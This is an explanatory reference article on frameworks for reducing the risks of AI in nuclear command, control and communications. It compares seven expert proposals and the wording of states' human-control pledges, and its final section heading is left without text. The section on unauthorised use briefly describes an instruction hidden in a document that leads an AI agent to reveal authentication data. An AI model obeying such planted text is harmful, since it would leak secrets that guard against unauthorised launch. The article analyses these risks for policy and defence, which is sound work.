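# Risk reduction frameworks for AI in nuclear weapon systems: their shared elements and their shortcomings

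## Where could AI enter nuclear command, and what could go wrong?

Risk reduction frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear weapon systems are sets of principles, technical requirements and diplomatic measures meant to keep AI from causing a nuclear accident, a mistaken launch or an unwanted escalation. Governments, research institutes and expert dialogues have proposed them. Most cover human control over nuclear decisions, testing, rules for data, safeguards against escalation, and accountability. No state has yet had to rely on one in a nuclear crisis, so the evidence for them is indirect and comes from experiments, simulations, the mathematics of reliability and the record of older nuclear safeguards.

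The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert. A false warning matters most for these because their owners can fire them at short notice.

### Authority and machinery

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces through planning, monitoring, deciding and directing. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, procedures and people through which that authority reaches the weapons. Retired US general Shanahan (2025) calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. US doctrine divides NC2 into five functions, and software could help with each.

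| Function | What it covers | Uses of software under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Readiness reports, models of how warheads age |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for using the weapons | Re-ranking targets as intelligence arrives |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, targets and world events | Sorting sensor data, detecting launches |
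| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | Summaries, forecasts, comparison of options |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute, terminate, destroy or disable | Composing and routing authenticated orders |

The US nuclear command network is large and old. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, an Institute for Security and Technology primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), cites an estimate of more than 200 ground, space and air systems. Most of these also serve conventional missions. India and Pakistan run smaller, more centralised networks, and China has less Cold War hardware to retrofit. The meaning of "NC3" also varies. In China it refers mainly to software and applications for command systems, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues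 (2025). Most public detail concerns the United States, which skews any general account.

### From sensor to head of state

Saltini and colleagues describe how a warning moves through the US chain. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and send the data to the ground, where software looks for signs of a launch, such as a strong thermal signature or a ballistic trajectory. Data that crosses a preset threshold triggers an alert automatically, but only once at least two independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a ground radar, have detected the threat. This requirement is called dual phenomenology. The alert goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where officers check it against other sources. Software calculates each missile's path, likely point of impact and time to impact, and decision aids set out the possible responses.

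If the president then decides to launch, a pre-programmed system composes an authenticated order, and the network carries it to silos, bombers and submarines by several routes, in case an attack has cut some of them.

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes less. A state that wants to be able to launch on warning (to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the attack lands) must be able to detect and confirm the attack, brief its leaders, reach a decision and transmit the order within that time. Shanahan writes that only minutes are available in such a case, compared with days or weeks in other crises. A state can wait if it is confident in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

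Neighbouring countries have even less time. During the conflict of May 2025, an Indian cruise missile hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. This is a politician's later account rather than a measurement, but it gives an idea of the pressure.

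### Three entry points

Most of the discussion concerns three places where AI could enter this chain: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. Strategic warning uses sensors and analysis to detect a possible attack. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data, tell warheads from decoys, and filter out false detections. A decision-support system gathers information, analyses it or recommends actions, but does not itself decide. With AI, it could summarise the situation and propose courses of action within moments. In adaptive targeting, software re-ranks targets and strike options as new intelligence arrives, and officers review the changes before anyone acts on them.

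Saltini and colleagues stress that warning, decision support and targeting form a cycle. Warning data feeds the decision aids, and the output of both feeds the target list, so an early error can carry through to the choice of targets.

### Four kinds of software

"AI" covers very different software in this debate, and the kind of software largely determines the kind of error.

Rule-based automation follows conditions that engineers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert if the heat exceeds a set value and the track curves in a specified way. Nuclear forces already depend on it. Saltini and colleagues list the threat-assessment algorithms in the US early-warning system and software that tracks the readiness of forces without manual polling. Engineers can trace a wrong alert back to a rule, but the rules may fail in situations the engineers did not foresee.

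Engineers build a machine-learning classifier by supplying labelled examples instead of rules. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until it sorts those examples well, and the program then gives each new case a score. A classifier can pick up patterns that no engineer could write down, but it is hard to establish why it gave a particular case a score of 0.97. A case unlike anything in the training data may also get a high score for bad reasons.

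Large language models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. They can summarise intelligence or draft options, but they can also present false content with confidence, a fault known as confabulation. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a June 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, lists confabulation among the main hazards of AI in NC3. In September 2025, Shanahan judged that even the most advanced language models were still too brittle and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions.

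An agent carries out a task over many steps by operating other software to open files, send messages and run programs. Shanahan warns that enforcing what an agent must not do will be far harder than directing it towards a task. If a classifier produces a wrong label, somebody may still catch it before acting on it, but an agent's error can be an action it has already taken.

Suppose a nuclear-armed state, State A, uses a machine-learning classifier to filter data from its infrared satellites before the data reaches its warning officers. The classifier gives every hot spot a score between 0 and 1, based on brightness, movement and duration. It sends hot spots that score above a threshold to the officers as possible missile launches, and logs the rest as harmless events, such as forest fires, gas flares or sunlight glinting off clouds.

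Lowering that threshold sends the officers more false alarms (false positives), while raising it increases the risk of missing a real attack (a false negative). No setting eliminates both errors unless the scores separate launches from fires perfectly.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a supervising person stops it. Neither phrase means much unless the action is specified. State A's filter cannot fire anything, so humans are in the loop for launching a weapon. They are at best on the loop for discarding hot spots, because the filter drops each one without approval and an officer would have to search the log to reverse it.

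People can also shift from one arrangement to the other without any change in the system's design. The Federation of American Scientists says automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, turns someone who makes the final decision into someone who watches the machine make it. An officer who approves every alert within two seconds is only nominally in the loop. Su and colleagues found no shared definition of either term among states, so promises that use them are hard to compare.

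### How an error becomes a catastrophe

Writers on nuclear risk often use "accident" to mean any nuclear war that nobody wanted. The term covers four different events, which call for different safeguards.

An accident is a detonation or launch that nobody intended. AI could contribute to one through routine maintenance. The US nuclear laboratories already use AI to model how warheads age. If such a model wrongly rated a worn safety component as sound, the component could stay in the weapon and fail in a fire years later. The warhead's other safety features would also have to fail before it detonated, and designers include several so that no single failure is enough.

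Unauthorised use is the deliberate launch or detonation of a weapon without an order from the lawful authority. The danger here is an AI agent with too much access. An attacker could hide an instruction in a document that the agent processes, causing it to reveal secret authentication data, which an insider could then use to send an order that looks genuine. The insider would also have to get past the electronic locks on the weapons and the two-person rule, which requires two people to act together.

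Inadvertent escalation begins when a state takes a step that it regards as limited or defensive, but that pushes its rival towards nuclear use. Suppose State A's filter labels a cluster of industrial fires as launches. The officers have doubts, but as a precaution State A disperses its bombers and sends submarines to sea. The alarm clears ten minutes later, but its rival, State B, has already seen the dispersal without knowing the reason for it and has begun to ready its own missiles.

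Miscalculation is an authorised decision based on a false belief about the facts or the rival's intentions. In a worse case, the filter gives the same fires scores near 1. The radar should show no missiles, but State A trained the radar's software on the same flawed simulations, so it shows missiles too. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or corrupts several supposedly independent safeguards at once. With a few minutes left, the leader orders retaliation against an attack that does not exist.

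In that last case, every lock, code and authentication procedure has worked, and a human has given a genuine order. These safeguards protect against accidents and unauthorised use but do very little against a leader who has been misinformed, which is why so much of the argument about AI concerns warning and advice rather than the launch itself. The four paths are hypothetical, and nothing here indicates how likely they are. Faulty warnings have, however, occurred without AI, including a Soviet false alarm in 1983.

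Missed attacks, or false negatives, are also a problem. Saltini and colleagues point out that they undermine deterrence, and Su and colleagues add that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike may lead states to adopt AI sooner and more widely.

### What AI might improve

One argument for using AI in early warning is the volume of data. C4ISRNET, a defence trade outlet, reported that US Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents a month. Northrop Grumman, a US defence company, has built a real filter like State A's for the Space-Based Infrared System, the US early-warning satellites. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports that there were some 1,200 false alarms for each real launch, and that the company's algorithms cut false missile tracks by 80 per cent.

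Taken together and at face value, those figures leave 240 false tracks for each real launch. A track that survives the filter is therefore still false about 99.6 per cent of the time, even if the filter never discards a real launch. Analysts gain a great deal of attention for the hard cases. They do not gain anything like proof of an attack, and the 80 per cent comes from the manufacturer's algorithms, not from a published record of operational use. (These are also raw tracks, which the warning system weeds out long before they could trouble a president.)

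*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two further uses. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and it could flag odd sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. The second use seems especially promising because technical faults have caused several past false alarms. Agahi cautions that software able to detect a launch may still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

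The Federation of American Scientists and Su and colleagues both suggest that faster processing could give leaders more time to decide. This is plausible, but the benefit is limited. AI can shorten the time spent sorting, comparing and summarising data, but it cannot slow the missile or let a radar confirm a launch before the missile has climbed into view. Governments do not publish how many minutes this processing takes now. The time saved also helps only if leaders use it to deliberate rather than to respond faster. Shanahan accepts that AI could have stabilising effects in early warning, but expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if it significantly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in them.

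### What nuclear forces use now

Two accounts from 2025 appear to contradict each other. In June, the Federation of American Scientists reported that "simpler forms of AI" are already used in parts of NC3, including early-warning sensors. In September, Shanahan reported seeing no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal NC2 procedures.

Much of this is due to how AI is defined. The memo names no particular system, but "simpler forms" would fit the automated threat assessment and pattern-matching already used in early warning. Whether NC3 contains AI today may therefore depend on whether the term covers such tools or only modern machine learning and language models. In November 2026, Agahi described existing US early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the incoming data.

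Definitions do not explain everything, though. Northrop Grumman's filter is machine learning on any definition, and US writers normally count early-warning satellites and their ground stations as part of NC3. Reim gave 2025 as the planned start of operational use, which is evidence of intent to field the filter but not proof that it was fielded. Shanahan also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. So Shanahan's statement probably holds only if "directly" and "formal" are read strictly. No state has announced a role for AI in the launch decision itself, but that is a much narrower claim than "no AI in NC3".

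By contrast, Saltini and colleagues infer from Strategic Command's plans and from AI companies' work with US nuclear laboratories that the integration of cutting-edge AI is very likely under way. The laboratory work is weak evidence for this, because testing a model on research tasks at Los Alamos is very different from installing it in a command centre.

In 2026, AI appeared to be entering nuclear command slowly and adjacent systems faster. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. In September the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, sought bids for AI that fuses sensor data on space and missile threats, in a call titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software must show results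 within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Its alerts should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", which leaves the degree of human control open.

Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the project in missile defence, where operators must allocate scarce interceptors quickly. The project is a request for tools rather than a fielded system, and it is not specifically nuclear, though conventional systems of this sort can inform nuclear decisions. Existing warning software is also changing. Space Operations Command, part of the US Space Force, accepted new data processing for its missile-warning satellites in September 2025 and credits it with greater speed and accuracy, though neither requires machine learning.

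Less is public about other states. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, who said in December 2024 that the AI his service was introducing for some routine operations had not yet been "fully studied and worked out". The British Ministry of Defence said in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications. China is fielding a layered network of early-warning radars and satellites, and India has reportedly negotiated with Russia for a long-range radar. As of October 2025, Su and colleagues had found no direct link between AI and states' efforts to build the early warning needed for a launch-on-warning posture, although many nuclear-armed states had explored the possibility.

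## Which frameworks exist, and which elements do they share?

Many writers have warned about AI in nuclear command. A framework goes further by naming the risks, proposing measures to reduce them and specifying who should act. An article about how a language model could mislead a president is only a warning. It starts to become a framework if it also recommends that early-warning officers practise spotting the model's errors in exercises run by the air force.

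Seven documents dated between February 2023 and September 2026 pass this test, though some barely do. Researchers and policy experts outside government wrote all seven, and none is binding on any state.

### Where the seven come from

The earliest of these frameworks is from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) looked for confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as a hotline or advance notice that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the project and was its first intended user.

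The team held workshops with officials and AI researchers and ran a table-top exercise in which players advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. AI's role grew each round, from early integration to data fusion, decision support and finally targeting. The players trusted human advisers more than machines. They had few objections to an algorithm for limiting casualties but many to one that estimated the risk of escalation. The policymakers tended to distrust what they found hard to understand, while the AI researchers doubted that some of the systems were realistic. This gap helps to explain why the project's four groups of measures include education for decision-makers, along with limits on the use of AI, shared safety standards and better crisis communication.

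Wehsener and colleagues rank measures by the effort and cooperation they require. For crisis communication, the low end of the scale is an ambassador's WhatsApp message to a counterpart about an incident with an AI weapon, and the high end is a hotline between the US, Russian and Chinese leaders. A government that cannot get a treaty can therefore still take smaller steps. However, the scale does not measure how much risk each step removes.

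*Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) presents the Guardrails and Self-Assessment framework, written for the European Leadership Network, a London-based group of political and security figures. Bianco and Paul designed it so that nuclear-armed states can start examining their own systems at once, without negotiating with anyone. They cover six technologies: AI, autonomous weapons and drones, counter-space weapons, cyber operations, deepfakes and quantum technologies. They expect these to cause more trouble in combination than separately. For instance, a deepfaked order would be more convincing if a cyberattack had already cut the channel for checking it.

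Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that a promise of human control does not guarantee any particular level of safety. They would replace lists of required features with a required result, an approach modelled on the regulation of nuclear power stations. In an example they take from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the regulator requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet but lets the skydiver choose between a rip-cord and an automatic device. For nuclear command, the required result would be a maximum yearly probability of an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree on such safety objectives first. The other nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (France, Russia and the United Kingdom) could join later.

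Experts from all five of those countries took part in the talks behind the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, ran the talks from January 2022 to December 2024 as the Normandy P5 Initiative. The Strategic Foresight Group then wrote the brief for the five governments with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. The brief proposes general principles, a ban on using AI against another state's nuclear systems, voluntary national audits, common testing standards and a crisis channel. It also proposes a later intergovernmental agency, which might at first only run training courses. The brief lists ten reasons why the P5 may fail to agree, including that a government that wants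 to spend heavily on these systems may deny the risks to keep public support.

The Federation of American Scientists memo of June 2025, written by a fellow on a six-month, part-time policy programme, is narrower and almost entirely domestic. It proposes that US agencies write a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear systems, covering confabulation, over-reliance by operators, and attacks on data and software. Five bodies would draft the assessment, including Strategic Command and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency). Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. DARPA and the digital office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the defence and energy departments jointly oversee the arsenal. The memo requests a framework rather than providing one, but it is more exact about tests and offices than most finished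 frameworks.

The October 2025 SIPRI report by Su and colleagues compares how states see the risks and offers options for governments with and without nuclear weapons. States could jointly identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. They could also include failures of AI models in fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways in which someone could use a weapon by mistake or without authority. Regulators could set stricter rules for riskier uses, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian software. Su and colleagues also suggest adapting a promise that technology companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, to shut down a model if its risks become intolerable. This promise is harder to apply to nuclear systems, because a state that shuts down its warning software in a crisis may be unable to detect an attack.

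Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the newest proposals, which date from September 2026, for the US and Chinese governments. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarizes them. Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants explicit red lines, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them.

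Both authors belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since October 2019. Its members had exchanged papers before. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* proposed an order of priority for US–Chinese rules, and Xiao (2025) replied for the Chinese side in an article with the same title. By the time of the new proposals, government talks on AI were also planned. The two heads of state had agreed in May 2026 to launch them, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

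### A self-assessment of State A's filter

Bianco and Paul's framework is the easiest of the seven to try, because it consists largely of questions. It sorts risks into three levels. Technology-inherent risks, such as malfunction and cyberattack, come from the technology's design and limits. Operational risks, such as automation bias and poor training, arise when people use it. Strategic risks concern stability and trust between states. A single error can pass through all three levels, as when the mislabelled fires in State A end up alarming State B.

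The working tables are in the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*. A count gives 41 guardrails for 14 risks, of four kinds:

| Kind of guardrail | Number | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 6 | Regular examination of what the technology does to nuclear command |
| Awareness and training | 7 | Teaching operators, planners and leaders about the risks |
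| Best practice | 22 | Recommended conduct for officials and operators |
| Pledge | 6 | A public commitment that a state makes on its own |

Each guardrail comes with one to three open-ended questions, about 80 in all, most of which begin with "how" or "what". Bianco and Paul wrote the guardrails with the United States, the United Kingdom and France in mind. The questions are for states that would rather not adopt guardrails but might still audit themselves in private.

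Suppose State A's defence ministry puts its filter through some of these questions. The answers and figures here are invented.

One best practice under malfunction is to use AI in NC3 only after "thorough testing", and the ministry must explain how it validates accuracy and against which benchmarks. Its engineers report that the filter sorted 99 per cent of 10,000 test cases correctly. However, the launches among those cases came from the same simulations that trained the filter, and none of the cases was a cluster of industrial fires. Bianco and Paul do not define "thorough", so an assessor could accept the 99 per cent figure without asking where the test cases came from.

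Another best practice listed under malfunction is to have backup systems, and the ministry has to judge how robust its backups are. The ministry answers that no alert counts until the radar confirms it. This is true, but the ministry overlooks the flawed training data that the radar's software shares with the filter. Bianco and Paul do mention "data diversity", but they list it under automation bias, where an engineer checking the backups has little reason to look.

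The questions on overreliance work better. One is whether the state has measurable indicators of it, such as patterns in operators' behaviour. To answer it, the ministry has to collect such data, and it finds that officers accepted 998 of the last 1,000 alerts, typically within two seconds. Nobody has ever reopened a hot spot that the filter discarded. Another question is what triggers an audit of an automated decision. In State A, only a false alarm does, so no audit has ever covered the discarded hot spots.

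The ministry decides that an officer will check 200 randomly chosen discards a week. This is only a small improvement, because if one discard in 100,000 is a real launch, the officer would find one about once in ten years. Checking the discards that scored just below the threshold would probably be more useful, but nothing in the questions would lead the ministry to do that either.

The ministry easily complies with the guardrail against delegating launch authority to machines because the filter has no such authority. State A can honestly make the matching public pledge of human control, but the pledge does not remove the false warning.

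At the strategic level, the ministry has to describe its channels for communicating with adversaries in a crisis. State A has a hotline to State B but no instruction to use it when bombers disperse on an unconfirmed warning, so the ministry adds one. If the instruction works, State B learns within minutes that the dispersal is a precaution, which may stop it from readying its own missiles.

In this example, the self-assessment leads to several sensible changes but can still leave the common-cause failure in place. The result depends heavily on who writes the answers, and there is no pass mark or outside reader. Bianco and Paul accepted these limits for the sake of speed, because they doubted that states would soon negotiate anything stronger. A state may well also be more candid in a document it never has to publish.

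### The seven compared

The coding in the next table is this reference's own. "Named" means that the authors call for a measure. "Procedure" means that they also describe, even briefly, how to carry it out. "Absent" means that they propose no measure, even if they discuss the problem. Escalation safeguards are measures that keep one state's error from provoking another state. Accountability covers who answers for a failure, and verification covers ways for outsiders to check that a state has kept its commitments.

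| Framework | Human control | Testing | Data and information security | Escalation safeguards | Accountability | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wehsener and colleagues | Named | Named | Procedure | Procedure | Named | Procedure |
| Bianco and Paul | Procedure | Named | Procedure | Procedure | Named | Absent |
| Saltini and Pan | Named | Procedure | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent |
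| Future of Life Institute | Procedure | Named | Procedure | Named | Named | Named |
| Federation of American Scientists | Procedure | Procedure | Procedure | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Su and colleagues | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | – |
| Sisson and Jiang, from The Straits Times | Named | – | – | Named | – | – |

A dash means the evidence does not show whether a framework includes that element. The papers by Sisson and Jiang may cover topics that Reuters did not mention. Su and colleagues use "verification" differently, in the engineering sense of checking software. They also spread their proposals across a discussion of options, so the table may miss some of them.

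Human control is the only element shared by all the frameworks in the table, but its meaning varies. The Future of Life Institute brief calls for an "air gap", meaning no electronic link between the launch command and the warning and decision-support systems, and for a second source of information alongside any probabilistic AI. The Federation of American Scientists wants trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and Bianco and Paul want simulation exercises and proficiency tests. An air gap stops software from firing a weapon, while the second source and the operator trials are meant to keep people from acting on a false warning.

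Six rows include testing, most without indicating how much is enough. Saltini and Pan describe the event tree, a method that starts with one error, such as an AI system hallucinating threat data, and branches at each safeguard that might catch it. Multiplying the chances of failure along a branch gives the probability that the error gets past every safeguard. The Federation's memo calls for measuring how often a model confabulates under a wide range of realistic conditions, using data that resembles what it would receive in service, even if that data is secret.

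The frameworks most often include procedures for data and information security, probably because their writers could borrow them from civilian practice. Bianco and Paul list penetration tests, encryption and monitoring for departures from normal behaviour. Some players in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise suggested returning to the last trusted dataset after a suspected poisoning (deliberate corruption of training data), but they were unsure whether this was feasible. The Future of Life Institute brief calls for research into redundant algorithms trained on different datasets to do the same task, a measure aimed directly at State A's hidden fault.

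Escalation safeguards range from hotlines to restraint in space. Bianco and Paul propose that states give notice before their satellites approach another state's, and that they digitally sign official images and recordings so that recipients can spot fakes. Wehsener and colleagues suggest extending the work of existing national cyber incident response teams, and their cross-border contacts, to cover AI. The Federation's memo and Saltini and Pan's article contain no such measures. Both deal with preventing errors, so a state that followed only these two would have no plan for the minutes after a failure.

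Accountability is the least developed of the widely shared elements. Six frameworks name it, but none has a procedure for it. Bianco and Paul come closest, with a pledge to audit automated tasks and hold individuals responsible for failures due to overreliance, but they let each state decide what would trigger an audit. The Federation's framework assigns tasks to particular offices but does not specify what happens if an office neglects them.

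Verification is the rarest element. Only Wehsener and colleagues describe methods, and theirs is the most disputable "Procedure" in the table. They describe zero-knowledge review, which lets a state prove a claim about its software mathematically without revealing the software, and tracking the sale of powerful processors. Knowing where the processors went would not establish what runs in a command centre. The Future of Life Institute brief says any demand for transparency about algorithms may be "utopian" and would leave it to the distant future.

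Frameworks with similar headings can also disagree in substance. Bianco and Paul want states to promise not to put AI into NC3 unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy". The Future of Life Institute brief starts from the premise that AI systems are not predictable, reliable or verifiable. If that premise is right, Bianco and Paul's promise would in practice ban AI from NC3. Saltini and Pan reject both keeping a human in the loop and excluding certain AI systems as a basis for safety because, in their view, neither guarantees that the risk of an accidental launch stays below any given level.

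### How independent is the agreement?

Seven documents favour human control, but their judgments are not independent. Alice Saltini contributed to several of them. She commented on drafts of Bianco and Paul's report, published her article with Pan five months later, and in 2025 co-wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's primer on nuclear command. Philip Reiner, who also co-wrote the primer, had worked on the institute's 2023 framework. Su and colleagues cite the primer, the Federation's memo and Saltini and Pan's article, from which they take the phrase "an illusion of safety". Wehsener and colleagues relied on a 2020 SIPRI study whose lead author later commented on drafts of the 2025 SIPRI report. Germany's foreign ministry funded both that report and Bianco and Paul's.

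This is not improper, since the field is small and drafts improve when specialists read them. But an idea can spread widely through such a network without anyone testing it again.

Some of the agreement comes from separate sources. The Federation of American Scientists memo takes its list of hazards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which did not write its AI risk guidance for any particular weapon. Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise raised the problems of poisoned data and over-trusting operators. This overlap between such different sources is stronger evidence for the concerns than another citation would be. The agreement on human control is weaker evidence because governments had already endorsed the principle. Saltini and Pan, Su and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute brief and the Reuters account of Jiang's proposal all refer to the same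 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024.

The two documents that came out of dialogues with Chinese experts deserve extra weight, since people from rival states have less reason to share assumptions. Still, experts in such dialogues do not commit their governments, and the Normandy brief lists none of its participants as signatories. The elements these two documents share with the Western ones are human control over nuclear use, a crisis channel, and restraint in attacking nuclear command systems. The two differ on the last element. The Normandy brief would rule out all cyberattacks on those systems, as would Bianco and Paul's pledge, while Sisson's rule, as The Straits Times reported it, would still allow one if a human ordered it.

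## What do states promise when they promise human control?

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States) have publicly promised that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ in scope. Some cover only the decision to use a weapon, which leaves a government free to automate the warnings and advice that lead up to it. Others also cover informing that decision, which includes warnings and advice, but how much they restrict automation there depends on terms that states have yet to define.

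### The operative words

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. In the same year, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted the paper *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* to the United Nations. As Shanahan quotes it, the paper promises "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions on nuclear use. This promise does not mention AI, so it applies equally to the rule-based automation that nuclear forces have used for decades.

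That phrase reappeared almost word for word in the blueprint from the September 2024 Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, one of a series of intergovernmental conferences that began in The Hague in 2023. The blueprint added that this was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

In a narrower statement two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but did not mention informing or executing that decision.

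In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the checking of orders from command authorities or the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. These clauses concern what happens after the president has decided, so they add almost nothing on warning or advice.

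The newest of the main texts is Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", whether or not they contain AI. It also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

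The table sets these wordings against the five functions of nuclear command.

| Function | "The decision to use" (Biden and Xi) | "Positive human actions" (section 1638) | "Informing and executing" (2022 US review, three-power paper, Seoul) | Control over NC3 systems (resolution 80/23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | No | No | Rarely | Only where it runs on NC3 systems |
| Planning | No | No | If critical to a decision | Only where it runs on NC3 systems |
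| Situation monitoring | No | No | If critical to a decision | Yes |
| Decision-making | The final choice only | No | Yes, including advice if critical | Yes |
| Force direction | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are interpretations of the wording, and a government could dispute any of them. Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on human control but have not clearly defined which actions must stay under it. Much of the vocabulary comes from international talks on lethal autonomous weapons, where states stress accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene but interpret each of these differently.

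### How much a human has to do

The texts also differ in what they require of the human. "In the loop" and "positive human actions" are strict terms because both require a person to act. "Oversight" is closer to a human on the loop, and "control and involvement" could mean either. Resolution 80/23 covers whole systems but uses one of the looser terms, while section 1638 is strict but covers only a short part of the chain. Of the texts compared here, only the 2022 posture review is both broad and strict, and a later president can replace it.

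State A's filter scores hot spots and discards those below a threshold. If State A adopted the Biden–Xi wording, it could still run the filter however it liked, because the filter never decides to use a weapon. The "positive human actions" wording would not restrict the filter either, because the filter does not carry out orders.

Under the "informing" wording, State A would have to decide whether discarding a hot spot is an action critical to informing its leader. A single discard almost never is, because nearly all discarded hot spots are forest fires or gas flares, but the practice of discarding them clearly is, because one wrong discard could hide an attack. If State A considers only single discards, it can leave the filter alone. If it considers the practice, a human has to approve something, which could be every discard (defeating the filter's purpose) or the filter's threshold, once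 a year.

Resolution 80/23 would require control over the filter as a system. State A could point to the officer who can switch it off and search its log. The ban on autonomously initiating decisions is harder to apply. If an AI-based system sent an automatic alert like the one in the US warning chain, lawyers could disagree over whether it had initiated a decision on nuclear use or only informed the people who might make one.

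None of these wordings would necessarily have prevented the miscalculation described earlier, in which State A's filter and radar both report missiles that do not exist. A human leader orders the retaliation, which fully keeps the Biden–Xi promise. Officers approve the alert before it reaches the leader, so State A could claim to have kept the "informing" promise too. Experiments can test whether people in that position catch a machine's errors, but no declaration sets a standard for how often they must.

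The "informing" wording goes further than the resolution in one respect. Shanahan points out that a very large number of networks and sensors outside NC3 feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see. Suppose an intelligence analyst uses a language model to summarise a crisis. The model is not part of a nuclear command system, so the resolution does not cover it, but its summary could be critical to informing the president. Shanahan wants US leaders to require, at a minimum, explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. Without a rule like this, officials who meant to keep the promise might not realise that it applied.

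These promises therefore depend heavily on the word "critical", which each government interprets for itself. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a US membership organisation, quotes the remark in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Five months before the remark, the United States had renewed its promise of human control over all actions critical to informing nuclear decisions. Both statements can be true if people check the analysis before it reaches the president, or if the command does not count the analysis as critical, but outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

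### The vote on resolution 80/23

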